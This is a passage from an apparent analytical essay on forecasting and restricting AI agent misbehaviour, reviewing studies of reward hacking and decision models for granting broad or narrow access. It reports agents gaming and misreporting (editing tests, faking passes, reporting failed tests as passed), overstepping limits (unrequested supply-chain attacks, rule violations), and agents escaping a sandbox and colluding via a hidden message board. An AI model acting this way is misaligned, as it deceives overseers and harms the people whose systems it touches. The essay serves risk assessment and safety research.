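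Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of a simulated workplace independently and at random, including threats to replace the model and conflicts between its goals and those of the people it worked for. This lets them draw causal conclusions about each feature, but task difficulty was not one of the 12. According to UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the model a goal or adding a conflict of goals changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. If the company's agent responded in the same way, its 4% rate would rise to about 6%.

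The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because the models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of the tests and the researchers had to redesign the situations until they did. The researchers also found that it made little difference whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. This is some evidence against the idea that agents weigh the benefits of cheating, although the researchers note that the models may have missed the difference because the descriptions were often subtle.

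### Repeated failure within a run

Agents may also become more likely to cheat the longer they fail. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal sign of this in three openly available models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two kinds of story and called it "task badness".

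To check what task badness measured, the researchers showed the models a message saying that a repair had failed its tests for the first, second or twentieth time. Task badness rose with the number of failures up to about ten. It did not rise comparably when they increased another number in the same message, the seconds the test had taken.

The researchers then followed Qwen on programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could succeed only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the first cheat, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the measured activity, and it fell sharply after a cheat. In runs without cheating, it rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. But 73% of those runs reached, at some point, the level at which the model cheated in other runs, so a high reading alone doesn't mean that the model is about to cheat.

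The researchers also tested whether task badness causes cheating by adding it to Qwen's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model worked. On one task, a moderate subtraction reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. On another, an addition raised it from 41% to 87%. The tasks did not change, and the model still recognised that the tests could not all pass. The experiment therefore changes q while holding d constant, which the comparisons between tasks cannot do. On the first task, subtracting a random pattern did not change the rate, but subtracting the pattern for nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, lowered it to 83%.

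These interventions were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so they probably exaggerate how much that rise matters. A stronger subtraction eliminated cheating, but the model then often reported failed tests as passed.

The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in cheating. In Gemma, changing task badness altered how often the model cheated on contradictory tests, but had no effect on a business assignment whose instructions didn't make clear whether the model could open a competitor's work.

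If the company's agent behaves like Qwen, harder work would raise its misbehaviour rate both by blocking it more often and by making it more likely to cheat each time it is blocked. Suppose that repeated failure overnight doubles the mostly honest agent's propensity from 0.08 to 0.16. On work that blocks it half the time, it would misbehave in 8% of runs, twice the forecast. The evidence for such an increase comes mainly from one fairly small model on impossible tasks, so the company should check for this risk but not treat the increase as an established correction to its forecast.

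### The Hugging Face incident

Difficulty is also a common explanation for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed environment while taking a hacking test. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

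Accounts differ on whether the agents could have completed their tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues call the test "very difficult" in one passage and "effectively impossible" in another. The second description is too strong if it applies to the whole test, because models had solved some of the tasks before. This follows from the figures Bouke used from OpenAI's report, which separate the tasks that no model had ever solved from the rest. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, or it may only be too hard for current models.

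Whether the tasks were impossible or only very hard may not matter much for the agent's behaviour at that moment, because it cannot complete them honestly either way. The difference does matter to test designers, who could repair or remove tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. If the tasks were only very hard, agents will face the same pressure whenever someone gives them work at the limit of their ability, and repairing the test will not prevent that.

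Bouke calculated that the never-solved tasks were far more likely than the others to come up on the message board, but this is only a correlation. An agent that fails for longer has more time to post messages, and a mention on the board doesn't show that an agent broke in. OpenAI also didn't run a comparison group with easier tasks and the same gaps in the sandbox. About 500 of the agents on the board did not take part in the attack, so a hard test did not make every agent behave the same way.

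### Misbehaviour on tasks that agents could do honestly

In the product model, an agent never misbehaves when it has an honest way to complete its task. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against this assumption. They gave five models routine jobs in simulated systems, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset, and made sure the agents could always finish as intended.

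The researchers varied three conditions independently. In some runs they added urgency, such as a deadline. In some they made available a tool that could carry out an unauthorised action. They also varied whether the agent could still see its rules. Agents that work for a long time have to summarise what they have done, and in some runs the researchers let this summary keep the task but leave out the prohibitions.

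The experiment consisted of 1,200 runs on six kinds of job. Agents committed no violations when no unauthorised action was available. The table shows how often they committed violations when an unauthorised action was available. Each figure is based on 150 runs, and the first row is derived from the published totals.

| | No added urgency | Added urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 8.7% | 10.0% |
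| Rules missing from the summary | 49.3% | 60.7% |

The missing rules had by far the largest effect. Urgency added 1.3 percentage points when the rules were visible and 11.4 points when they were not. Ying and colleagues report an average effect of 3.2 points for urgency, but the agent had no way to break a rule in half of those runs, so the average understates urgency's effect when an agent can break one.

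On ten further kinds of job, all urgent and all with an unauthorised tool available, the agents violated their limits in 62% of 250 runs when the rules were missing and in none of another 250 when the rules were restored. The researchers conclude that task difficulty was not the main cause of these failures. That is right for these jobs, which were equally hard in both conditions. It doesn't show that difficulty is unimportant in general, because an honest way to do the job was available in every run.

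An agent that breaks a rule missing from its context also needs a different remedy from one that breaks a rule it can still see. The remedy is to keep the rule in the context, which requires neither easier tasks nor fewer tools. The company should consider this before it lets an agent run overnight. Suppose the agent's summary drops the rules in 10% of runs, and the agent oversteps them in 55% of those. That alone would produce a misbehaviour rate of 5.5%, more than the vendor's entire 4%, even if nothing ever blocked the agent.

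The agents that could see their rules still violated them in 28 of 300 runs in the first set of jobs. This puts r, the probability of misbehaving when nothing blocks the agent, at about 0.09 for those jobs, but it was zero on the other ten. The simulated workplaces of Järviniemi and colleagues provide further examples, several of which involved routine work that the models could have done, such as filtering spam. A few of these cases look harmless on closer inspection. In one setting, recent Claude models failed to send an email that the user had asked for, often because they stopped to ask for clarification.

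### Different models on the same tasks

Models of similar ability often cheat at different rates on the same tasks, which suggests that difficulty does not explain most misbehaviour. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider set of games, including 11 in which the answer was in a file the agent could find. Each run consisted of three games.

| Model | Runs in which it read the answer | Games it won, among those without cheating |
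|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 66% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 34% |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won almost the same share of the games in which they did not cheat, but o3 read the answer about 16 times as often. This suggests a real difference in their propensity to cheat. However, if o3 cheated mostly in games it was losing, the remaining games were the easier ones, and its win rate overstates its skill.

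This problem does not arise for GPT-5.4 mini because it never read the answer. It lost about two thirds of its games, so difficulty alone did not make it cheat. Either it has a low propensity for this kind of cheating or it did not consider looking for the file. But it cheated in 40% of runs on the games with a bug in the code, so a test that offered only the answer file would have greatly underestimated its tendency to cheat.

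Hiding the answer better also changes which models look honest. In another experiment with Wordle, the researchers put the answer file in six places that were progressively harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, but never read it when they had to find it themselves. The puzzle was equally hard throughout, so the change in behaviour came only from how hard the file was to reach.

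Prasad and colleagues also found that some models cheated far more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76.1% of its runs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in only 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It cheated in 46.8% of the other 79. The software around each model also differed, which could have caused some of the variation, so the researchers reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same software for both. Neither model's rate changed significantly.

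Models varied similarly in the programming study. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious search on nine of the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects. On the same ten tasks, Kimi K2.7 did so only on the build configuration task, where Gui considers the search legitimate. Claude Opus 4.8 also did so only on that task, out of all 20 in the study. These differences could come partly from some models being better at programming and getting stuck less often. They do not come from some models being better at cheating, because the searches could not succeed.

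### When skill at misbehaving differs

Models can also differ in how well they carry out an unauthorised action, so a count of completed harm partly reflects ability. The Next Web reported an example in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assignment.

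Astra's higher rate of successful attacks could reflect greater skill, a greater inclination to exceed its instructions, or both. If each model attempted the attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, and the whole gap would be due to skill. Astra is the more capable model, so this explanation is a serious possibility. If instead both models succeeded every time they tried, Astra would have made 4.6 times as many attempts as Sol, and the whole gap would be due to how often they tried.

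Sol could even be the more likely agent to attempt the attack. If it attempted the attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in about one attempt in ten, it would complete the attack in only 6.3% of runs. A principal who chose Sol for its lower completion rate would then have the agent that attempts the attack more often.

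## When does the uncertainty change which restriction is right?

The company needs to know why its agent misbehaved in 4% of the tests only if an agent that is quick to cheat should face different restrictions from one that is mostly honest. To find out, the company has to estimate what each package of restrictions is worth.

### What narrow and broad access are worth

Suppose a task under broad access is worth 1 unit on average if the agent does nothing unauthorised, counting the tasks it cannot finish. Suppose also that each misbehaviour loses 10 units of value, perhaps because engineers need days to find and undo it. Broad access is then worth 1 − 10m per task, where m is the misbehaviour rate on the new work. Narrow access is worth 0.2, because small repairs are less valuable and an engineer has to review each one. These payoffs are invented, but a company choosing between broad and narrow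 access has to make similar assumptions, even if it never writes them down.

Suppose the company also estimates that the large tasks will block the agent 60% of the time, so d = 0.60.

| | Quick to cheat (q = 0.40) | Mostly honest (q = 0.08) | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate under broad access | 24% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| Value of broad access | −1.4 | 0.52 | −0.44 |
| Value of narrow access | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
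| Value of the better package | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

If the company thinks the two explanations are equally likely, it should choose narrow access. If it could learn the truth first, it would switch to broad access whenever the agent turned out to be mostly honest, and would average 0.36 per task, which is 0.16 more than if it always chose narrow access. This gain is the value of information, the most that the company should give up to find out which explanation is right. Over 1,000 tasks, it equals the value of 160 large tasks.

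Broad access is the better choice only if the probability that the agent is mostly honest exceeds five sixths. Engineers who start out thinking this is three times as likely as the alternative put the probability at 75%, and the vendor's 4% gives them no reason to change that estimate. At 75%, broad access is worth 0.04, so they should still choose narrow access. Learning whether the agent is mostly honest is worth 0.24 per task to them, more than it is to someone at even odds, because it is more likely to change their choice.

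The cost of a misbehaviour matters as much as these odds. If each one cost 3, broad access would be worth 0.28 even with the agent that is quick to cheat. If each one cost 20, broad access would be worth 0.04 even with the mostly honest agent. In both cases the company should make the same choice under either explanation, so it gains nothing by learning which is true. The explanations favour different packages only if a misbehaviour costs between about 3.3 and 16.7. That range widens to about 1.3 to 33 if the company considers every propensity that fits the 4%, from 0.04 to 1.

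### When the ambiguity does no harm

If the new work is exactly as hard as the vendor's tests, the misbehaviour rate stays at 4% under both explanations, and broad access is worth 0.6. This result does not depend on the product model. Whatever causes the misbehaviour, the test rate estimates the new rate directly if the company's tasks are in effect a random sample from the pool the vendor used, the agent has the same tools, instructions and time, and it behaves the same way when it is not being tested. But a company that wants broad access usually wants it for harder work.

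The company can also forecast the rate without knowing q, from the ratio of the new work's difficulty to that of the tests. With the payoffs above, it only needs to know whether this ratio is below two, which would keep the rate below 8% and make broad access better than narrow access. Since the new work blocks the agent 60% of the time, the ratio is below two if the vendor's tasks blocked it more than 30% of the time.

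Sometimes the ratio is known even though neither difficulty is. Suppose half of the company's tasks are the same kind as the vendor's and the other half are so simple that they never block the agent. The ratio is then one half and the forecast is 2%, however difficult the vendor's tasks are.

This forecast requires more assumptions than the one for equally hard work. It assumes that the agent misbehaves only when stuck, though the agents that overstepped their limits on routine jobs cast doubt on this. It also assumes that a stuck agent is just as likely to misbehave on harder tasks, which Qwen's response to repeated failure calls into question.

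Another approach is to give the agent only tasks no harder than those in the tests. The ratio is then at most one, so the rate is at most 4% under either explanation. This bound holds even if the propensity differs between tasks, provided it is no higher on the easier ones and the agent is no more inclined to misbehave when it has an honest route than when it is stuck.

The limit has to apply to each task, because a limit on average difficulty can fail. Suppose each of the vendor's tasks blocked the agent half the time, and the agent cheated in 8% of the runs where it got stuck, or 4% of all runs. Of the company's tasks, 40% are impossible and 60% are trivial, so their average difficulty is 0.40, lower than the vendor's 0.50. If the agent cheats on a fifth of the impossible tasks, it will cheat in 8% of all runs, twice the rate in the vendor's tests.

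It is also hard to say which tasks fall within the limit. A task that would block the agent 30% of the time is easier than the vendor's tests if the agent is mostly honest, but three times as hard if it is quick to cheat. So the company can't set the limit as a number and has to judge whether a task resembles the ones the vendor tested. The vendor's general description is probably too vague for this, but a full list of the tested tasks might be enough.

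The company could compare features such as task length. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with tools exploited loopholes. Cheating was rare on tasks of one or two linked steps, rose moderately up to four steps and jumped at five. A test made up of two-step tasks would be poor evidence about an agent that works overnight, although length is not the same as difficulty.

If the company can enforce such a limit, it may not need to settle the question. Suppose the permitted tasks, done with the tools that broad access provides, are worth 0.8 each before subtracting any harm. At a misbehaviour rate of 4% or less, this third package is worth at least 0.4 per task under either explanation, twice as much as narrow access. Learning which explanation is correct would then be worth at most 0.06 per task instead of 0.16, because the company would gain only if the agent proved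 mostly honest, and the gain would be from 0.4 to 0.52.

### What different restrictions act on

The rate of completed misbehaviour is q × d × (1 − e), where e is the probability that an attempt fails. Cutting any one of q, d or (1 − e) by a given proportion therefore cuts the rate by the same proportion. For broad access to match narrow access, the rate for the agent that is quick to cheat must fall by two thirds, from 24% to 8%. The mostly honest agent needs no cut, because it would misbehave in only 8% of runs even if every task were impossible.

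| Restriction | What it acts on | What it must achieve if the agent is quick to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Difficulty | Block the agent 20% of the time, not 60% |
| Fewer tools, or tests the agent cannot edit | Opportunity | Stop two thirds of attempts |
| Retraining | Propensity | Lower q from 0.40 to 0.13 |
| A permitted way to report a blocked task | The effect of difficulty | Replace two thirds of the cheating with reports or honest stops |

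If the agent is mostly honest, limiting its tasks gives up valuable work to prevent misbehaviour that would rarely have happened. Retraining also does little for such an agent. It is most useful with an agent that is quick to cheat, and it could help on every kind of task, but a company that deploys someone else's model usually can't retrain it.

Restricting an agent's opportunities to misbehave is attractive because it can work without the company knowing which agent it has. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, closing loopholes in the test environment reduced cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Protecting the scoring system helped most, followed by limiting access to files. If the company could achieve the same 88% reduction, the two possible rates would fall from 24% to 3% and from 4.8% to 0.6%. Broad access would then be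 worth 0.70 or 0.94, and the company could grant it under either explanation.

The company is unlikely to close every loophole, since its own systems probably offer an agent more of them than a test environment does, including some that nobody has found. Restrictions that remove opportunities to cheat can also interfere with honest work. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated successful cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without editing them restored their performance, but they could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

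A restriction can increase misbehavior if it removes honest ways to complete tasks. Suppose the company withdraws internet access, which stops a quarter of attempts to misbehave but also raises the share of tasks that block the agent from 60% to 90%. The agent that is quick to cheat will then misbehave in 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 27% of runs, up from 24%, and the mostly honest agent in 5.4%, up from 4.8%.

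Limiting the number of attempts has a smaller effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. A company that allows only one attempt would lose a few percentage points of honest success in exchange for a modest reduction in cheating.

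### A permitted way to report a blocked task

An agent that gets stuck will be less likely to cheat if it has an acceptable way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* includes a simple version that lets the agent flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. On tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

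Instructions can have a similar effect. On smaller programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On larger tasks, the rates were 66% under a loose prompt and 54% under a strict one, so the company should not assume a good prompt will be enough for its harder work.

The most informative experiment on reporting is in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, most of which rejected correct solutions. Some runs included an escalation channel, a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer, and some included a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. Each model attempted each problem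 five times in every condition, for 360 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated in either of the ways the policy prohibited.

| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The policy document alone reduced cheating more than the tool alone, and using both reduced it most. A short instruction not to cheat, on its own, reduced the cheating rate only to 16.9%. The two measures rarely, if ever, made agents give up on problems they could solve. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

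These rates also depend on both propensity and difficulty, because an agent that happens to write the one solution a faulty checker accepts does not get stuck. But every condition used the same models and problems. If the measures did not change how often the agents got stuck, the ratio between two rates equals the ratio between two propensities, whatever the difficulty. On that assumption, the combined measures reduced the propensity to cheat when stuck to about 22% of its original value, although the experiment does not show what the propensity was before or after.

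The models behind this average differed greatly. Six of the eight never cheated when they had both the policy and the tool. The other two, both from Google, still did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate fell only from 55.6% to 24.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 24.4% to 17.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither, but with 45 runs per condition this could be chance.

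There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The nine problems came from one benchmark, and their cheating rates before any intervention ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. The prompt also included advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice. Gomez excluded models that cheated in fewer than 4 of 45 initial runs, and those runs also served as the baseline for at least seven of the eight models she kept. A model that was included because it happened to cheat unusually often in those runs would probably have cheated less later without any intervention.

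The count also includes some fairly harmless behaviour. In 30 of the 85 baseline runs that counted as cheating, the agent edited the tests but submitted a correct solution. Leaving out such runs lowers the rates to 15.3% without the measures and 3.6% with both, so the two measures together still cut the rate by about three quarters.

Gomez points out that agents that filed a report cheated in the same run in only 2 of 154 cases. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because the agents that chose to report might have behaved well anyway. All but one of the reports identified the real defect, so reviewers would learn what to repair, and each repair would allow the next agent to do the task honestly.

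If the company's agent responded like the average in this experiment, its rate under broad access would fall from 24% to 5.4%, or from 4.8% to 1.1%. Broad access would then be worth 0.46 or 0.89, and would be the right choice either way. If the agent were quick to cheat and responded like Gemini 3.1 Pro, its rate would fall only to 10.5%. Broad access would then be worth −0.05, and the company should stay with narrow access. The company would therefore have to measure how its own agent responds, which may be easier than finding out why it misbehaved in the vendor's tests.

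All nine problems contained a defect that an agent could point to. An agent stuck because the work is beyond its ability has to report its own limits instead, which it may be less willing to do. Gomez also ran nine hard problems with correct checkers, without either measure, and cheating was close to zero. That could mean agents seldom cheat when a task is hard but fair, or that they often solved these problems and had no reason to cheat. If the first explanation is right, a company whose tasks are hard but well specified has less reason to worry about cheating. But broad access brings vague and conflicting requirements, which are more like the faulty checkers.

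Reporting also may not overcome every habit learned in training. According to Gomez, OpenAI found that one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had probed beyond its limits increasingly often during training, and that the training had rewarded this. She suggests that such a habit may be harder to redirect with a tool, though her experiment cannot show whether this explains the Gemini results.

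### Expected value or worst case?

The comparison of narrow and broad access used expected value, which weights each explanation by its probability. A company that distrusts its own probabilities might instead choose the package with the best worst case. Under that rule, narrow access is always the choice, because its worst outcome across the two explanations is 0.2, compared with −1.4 for broad access. Expected value leads to a different choice only if the company is more than five sixths sure that the agent is mostly honest.

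A pure worst-case rule has a serious flaw here because it makes the vendor's test irrelevant. An agent that cheats every time it gets stuck (q = 1) could produce any misbehaviour rate above zero, however low, if the tests rarely blocked it. Its rate on the new work would be 60% whether the vendor had reported 4% or 0.4%. The company would therefore reject broad access after almost any test result, unless it also learned something about how hard the tests were.

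*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out the case for expected value. The paper first considers when a principal should be willing to leave every possible decision to an agent. If the two have the same values, the condition comes from a theorem by Dorst and colleagues: the principal must trust the agent so completely that, on learning that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects the same. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the condition is also very demanding. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

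An agent that sometimes fakes a test result when stuck doesn't meet this condition, so even proof that it is mostly honest would not justify giving it every kind of task. But it may still be rational to delegate a particular kind of work to an imperfect agent. Herrmann and colleagues compare how well the principal would handle the problems she would face with how well the agent would handle its own. The two sets of problems can differ because an agent may have options the principal lacks, which they call its reach.

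In their example, two people with the same beliefs and values decide whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. One can open three boxes, and the other can open those three plus two more that contain only gains. On a scale where lower is better, the person with three boxes scores −0.11 and the person with five scores −1.57, so delegating to the second person is better. The company's case is less favourable because broad access lets the agent take on tasks that block it more often as well as more valuable ones.

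Their score differs from the expected payoff because it counts a missed gain as a loss. Suppose a principal always collects a gain of 0.5, while an agent faces gains of 2 and collects half of them. On average, the agent earns 1, twice as much as the principal, but also misses gains worth 1, so the principal scores higher. When the problems differ, as they do between narrow and broad access, the company should compare expected payoffs directly.

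A bigger limitation for the company is that the theory assumes the principal already has probabilities for what the agent believes and wants. It does not explain how to get them, and the vendor's 4% figure does not provide them.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who uses an AI to decide which patients should get a risky treatment, worth +1 to a patient who benefits and −1 to one who does not. The AI either shares the designer's goal or tries to do as much harm as it can. The designer takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and the weight on the worst case can be read as the probability that the AI is hostile. In the first version of the paper, the designer should ignore the AI entirely if this weight exceeds one half.

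The same method gives a much lower threshold when applied to the company's two explanations. Broad access is better only if the weight on the worst case is below one sixth. With broad rather than narrow access, the company gains 0.32 if the agent is mostly honest and loses 1.6 if it is quick to cheat. In *Friend or Foe*, the designer stands to lose about as much as she could gain, so she can accept a higher chance that the AI is hostile.

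The June 2026 revision adds a limit on how many patients are treated, with the AI choosing which ones. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit. In the first version, a hostile AI could mislead the designer into treating the other 60%, for a loss of 0.6. If the designer fixes the share treated at 40%, the loss cannot exceed 0.4. But Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI can use any information, tightening the limit reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount.

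The company would face the same problem if it gave the agent broad access for only one task in ten. Its possible gain over narrow access would fall from 0.32 to 0.032 per task and its possible loss from 1.6 to 0.16, so the loss would still be five times the gain. At even odds, the company would do better with narrow access alone. The small trial could still be worthwhile because the company could learn about the agent from it, a benefit that a calculation for a one-off decision leaves out.

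Fudenberg and Liang restrict what the AI can know to improve the trade-off. If a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI may use information that identifies patients who would clearly benefit, but the designer may limit information that identifies patients the treatment would harm. In one example, four patients in nine would benefit, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI's information is unrestricted and four patients in nine are treated, using the AI is worth −1/9, so the designer does better to ignore it. If she ensures that every group the AI can identify has at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and treats only a sixth of the patients, using the AI is worth +1/36.

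By analogy, the company should look for restrictions that hinder misbehaviour more than honest work. Read-only tests are a good example, and so is a reporting tool. Withdrawing a password that opens both the data the agent needs and the data it should leave alone is a bad example, because it hinders honest work as well as misbehaviour. The theorem doesn't prove this for coding agents, but the experiments with read-only tests and closed loopholes support it.

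Under another theorem in the revision, a cautious designer should rely on the AI only for patient groups whose chance of benefit is close to one half, and should withdraw it from the more clear-cut groups first. If three groups have chances of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, the group at 1/10 loses the AI first and the group at 4/9 loses it last. Near one half, the designer has more room to restrict the information that a hostile AI could exploit. The designer can easily apply this rule because they know each group's chance of benefit. The company has no comparable figure because it does not know how often the vendor's tasks blocked the agent.

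The assumption that an AI is either fully aligned or fully hostile also fits the company's agent poorly. An agent that fakes a result when it cannot pass a test still does honest work whenever it can, and it is not trying to do as much harm as possible. The harm it causes depends on how often it gets stuck, which *Friend or Foe* leaves out. A company that plans for a fully hostile agent may give up too much useful work. It may also overlook a remedy that gives up less, which is to help the agent get stuck less often.

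## Which tests can separate the two?

The company needs a different kind of test to find out whether its agent is quick to cheat or mostly honest. The vendor's 1,000 runs did not favour either explanation. Fewer than 20 runs on tasks with no honest solution would, on average, favour the correct explanation by 100 to 1. The table lists the main test designs, starting with the least informative.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes |
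|---|---|---|
| One agent on easier and harder tasks | How many times as often the harder tasks block it | Its propensity does not change with difficulty |
| Several agents on the same tasks | Ratios between their propensities | Each kind of task blocks every agent equally often |
| The same, with one known agent or task | Every propensity and difficulty | The known value is right |
| Impossible tasks | Propensity | The agent acts as it would when stuck on ordinary work |
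| Ordinary tasks, a random half of them made impossible | Propensity and difficulty | The agent treats an added obstacle like any other |
| Ordinary tasks, with a record of when the agent got stuck | Propensity and difficulty | The record is right |

Experiments like Roth and colleagues', which make a puzzle harder for one agent, belong in the first row. If the misbehaviour rate rises from 4% to 20% and the agent's propensity stays the same, the harder version blocks the agent five times as often. The propensity could still be anything from 0.20 to 1.

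### Several agents on the same tasks

In a crossed design, several agents all attempt the same several kinds of task. Suppose two agents attempt an easier and a harder set and misbehave at these rates:

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4% | 20% |
| Agent B | 0.8% | 4% |

If each set blocks both agents equally often, A's propensity is five times B's, but the table doesn't determine either value. Propensities of 0.40 and 0.08 fit if the two sets block the agents 10% and 50% of the time, and propensities of 0.80 and 0.16 fit equally well if the sets block them 5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying both propensities by a constant and dividing both blocking rates by the same constant leaves all four rates in the table unchanged.

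The constant has limits because A's propensity is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so B's is at most 0.20. Comparing an agent with a worse one therefore sets an upper limit on its propensity, which a single rate of 4% does not.

The design can also show that the product model is wrong. If B had misbehaved on 10% of the harder tasks, A's rate of misbehavior would have been five times B's on one set and twice B's on the other, and no combination of propensities and difficulties would fit those rates.

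The assumption of equal blocking is hard to satisfy because weaker programmers get stuck more often. A crossed design may not reveal the problem. If A and B had the same propensity but A got stuck five times as often on each set, the four rates could match the table exactly.

Testers can reduce this problem by choosing tasks on which the agents are about equally capable. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to study how well 14 language models work out what a vague request means. On shopping tasks with clear instructions, all the models scored between 81% and 88%. When the request was vague and the models had to question a simulated shopper, their average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 means always ranking the right product first among 15.

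The models differed much more in capability on two other sets of tasks, professional work and computer commands. The researchers estimated that capability accounted for 43% of the variation in scores on professional work and 50% on computer commands, while a part independent of capability accounted for 39% on each. The estimates are imprecise with only 14 models, but models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, even after the researchers removed the effect of capability.

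Dai and colleagues show that, by measuring capability separately, testers can find stable differences between models that capability doesn't explain. Those differences are in "task alignment", their term for the skill of recovering the task the user had in mind, so the result does not show that cheating varies independently of capability.

### Anchors

An anchor is an agent whose propensity, or a task whose difficulty, the tester knows independently. If the company knew that agent B's propensity was 0.08, it could work out that A's is 0.40 and that the two sets of tasks block the agents 10% and 50% of the time. An error in the anchor would make these other values wrong too. If B's true propensity is 0.10, then A's is 0.50, and the tasks block the agents 8% and 40% of the time.

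Making a task with a known difficulty is much easier than finding an agent with a known propensity, which somebody has to measure first. If the tester writes a task that has no honest solution, d = 1 for every agent, however skilled. This also removes the problem of agents getting stuck at different rates.

### How many impossible tasks are enough?

On impossible tasks the misbehaviour rate equals the propensity, so the company would see a rate near 40% if its agent is quick to cheat and near 8% if it is mostly honest. Each run in which the agent cheats multiplies the odds of "quick to cheat" by 0.40 / 0.08 = 5. Each clean run multiplies the odds of "mostly honest" by 0.92 / 0.60 = 1.53. Because odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the average gain per run towards the correct explanation is

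- 0.40 × ln 5 − 0.60 × ln 1.53 = 0.387 if the agent is quick to cheat
- 0.92 × ln 1.53 − 0.08 × ln 5 = 0.264 if it is mostly honest

Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of ln 100 = 4.61. On average, that takes 4.61 / 0.387 = 11.9 runs in the first case and 4.61 / 0.264 = 17.4 in the second.

These are averages, and a single test can give weaker evidence. In 18 runs, a mostly honest agent has only a 57% chance of producing evidence as strong as 100 to 1, because two cheats lower the odds to 37 to 1. With 40 runs, the chance is about 96% for either agent. The result also shows how hard the vendor's tests were. If the agent's propensity is 0.40, the vendor's tasks must have blocked the agent in 0.04 / 0.40 = 10% of runs.

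In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the general rule that the evidence from a clean run depends on the gap between the rates that two rival hypotheses predict. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A clean run provides 0 bits on the vendor's tests and 0.62 bits on an impossible task.

Impossible tasks work well here because 0.40 and 0.08 are far apart. Small propensities are much harder to tell apart. By Kaur's formula, a tester who wants odds of 10 to 1 that harm occurs in 0.5% of trials rather than 1% needs 458 trials without harm. Forty runs are therefore too few for a company that fears a rare but disastrous action.

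### What agents do on impossible tasks

In published studies, the rate of cheating on impossible tasks ranges from zero to 100%. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In one case, the package was on a company server that the agent could not reach. The software's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. The table shows how many of each model's 16 runs ended that way.

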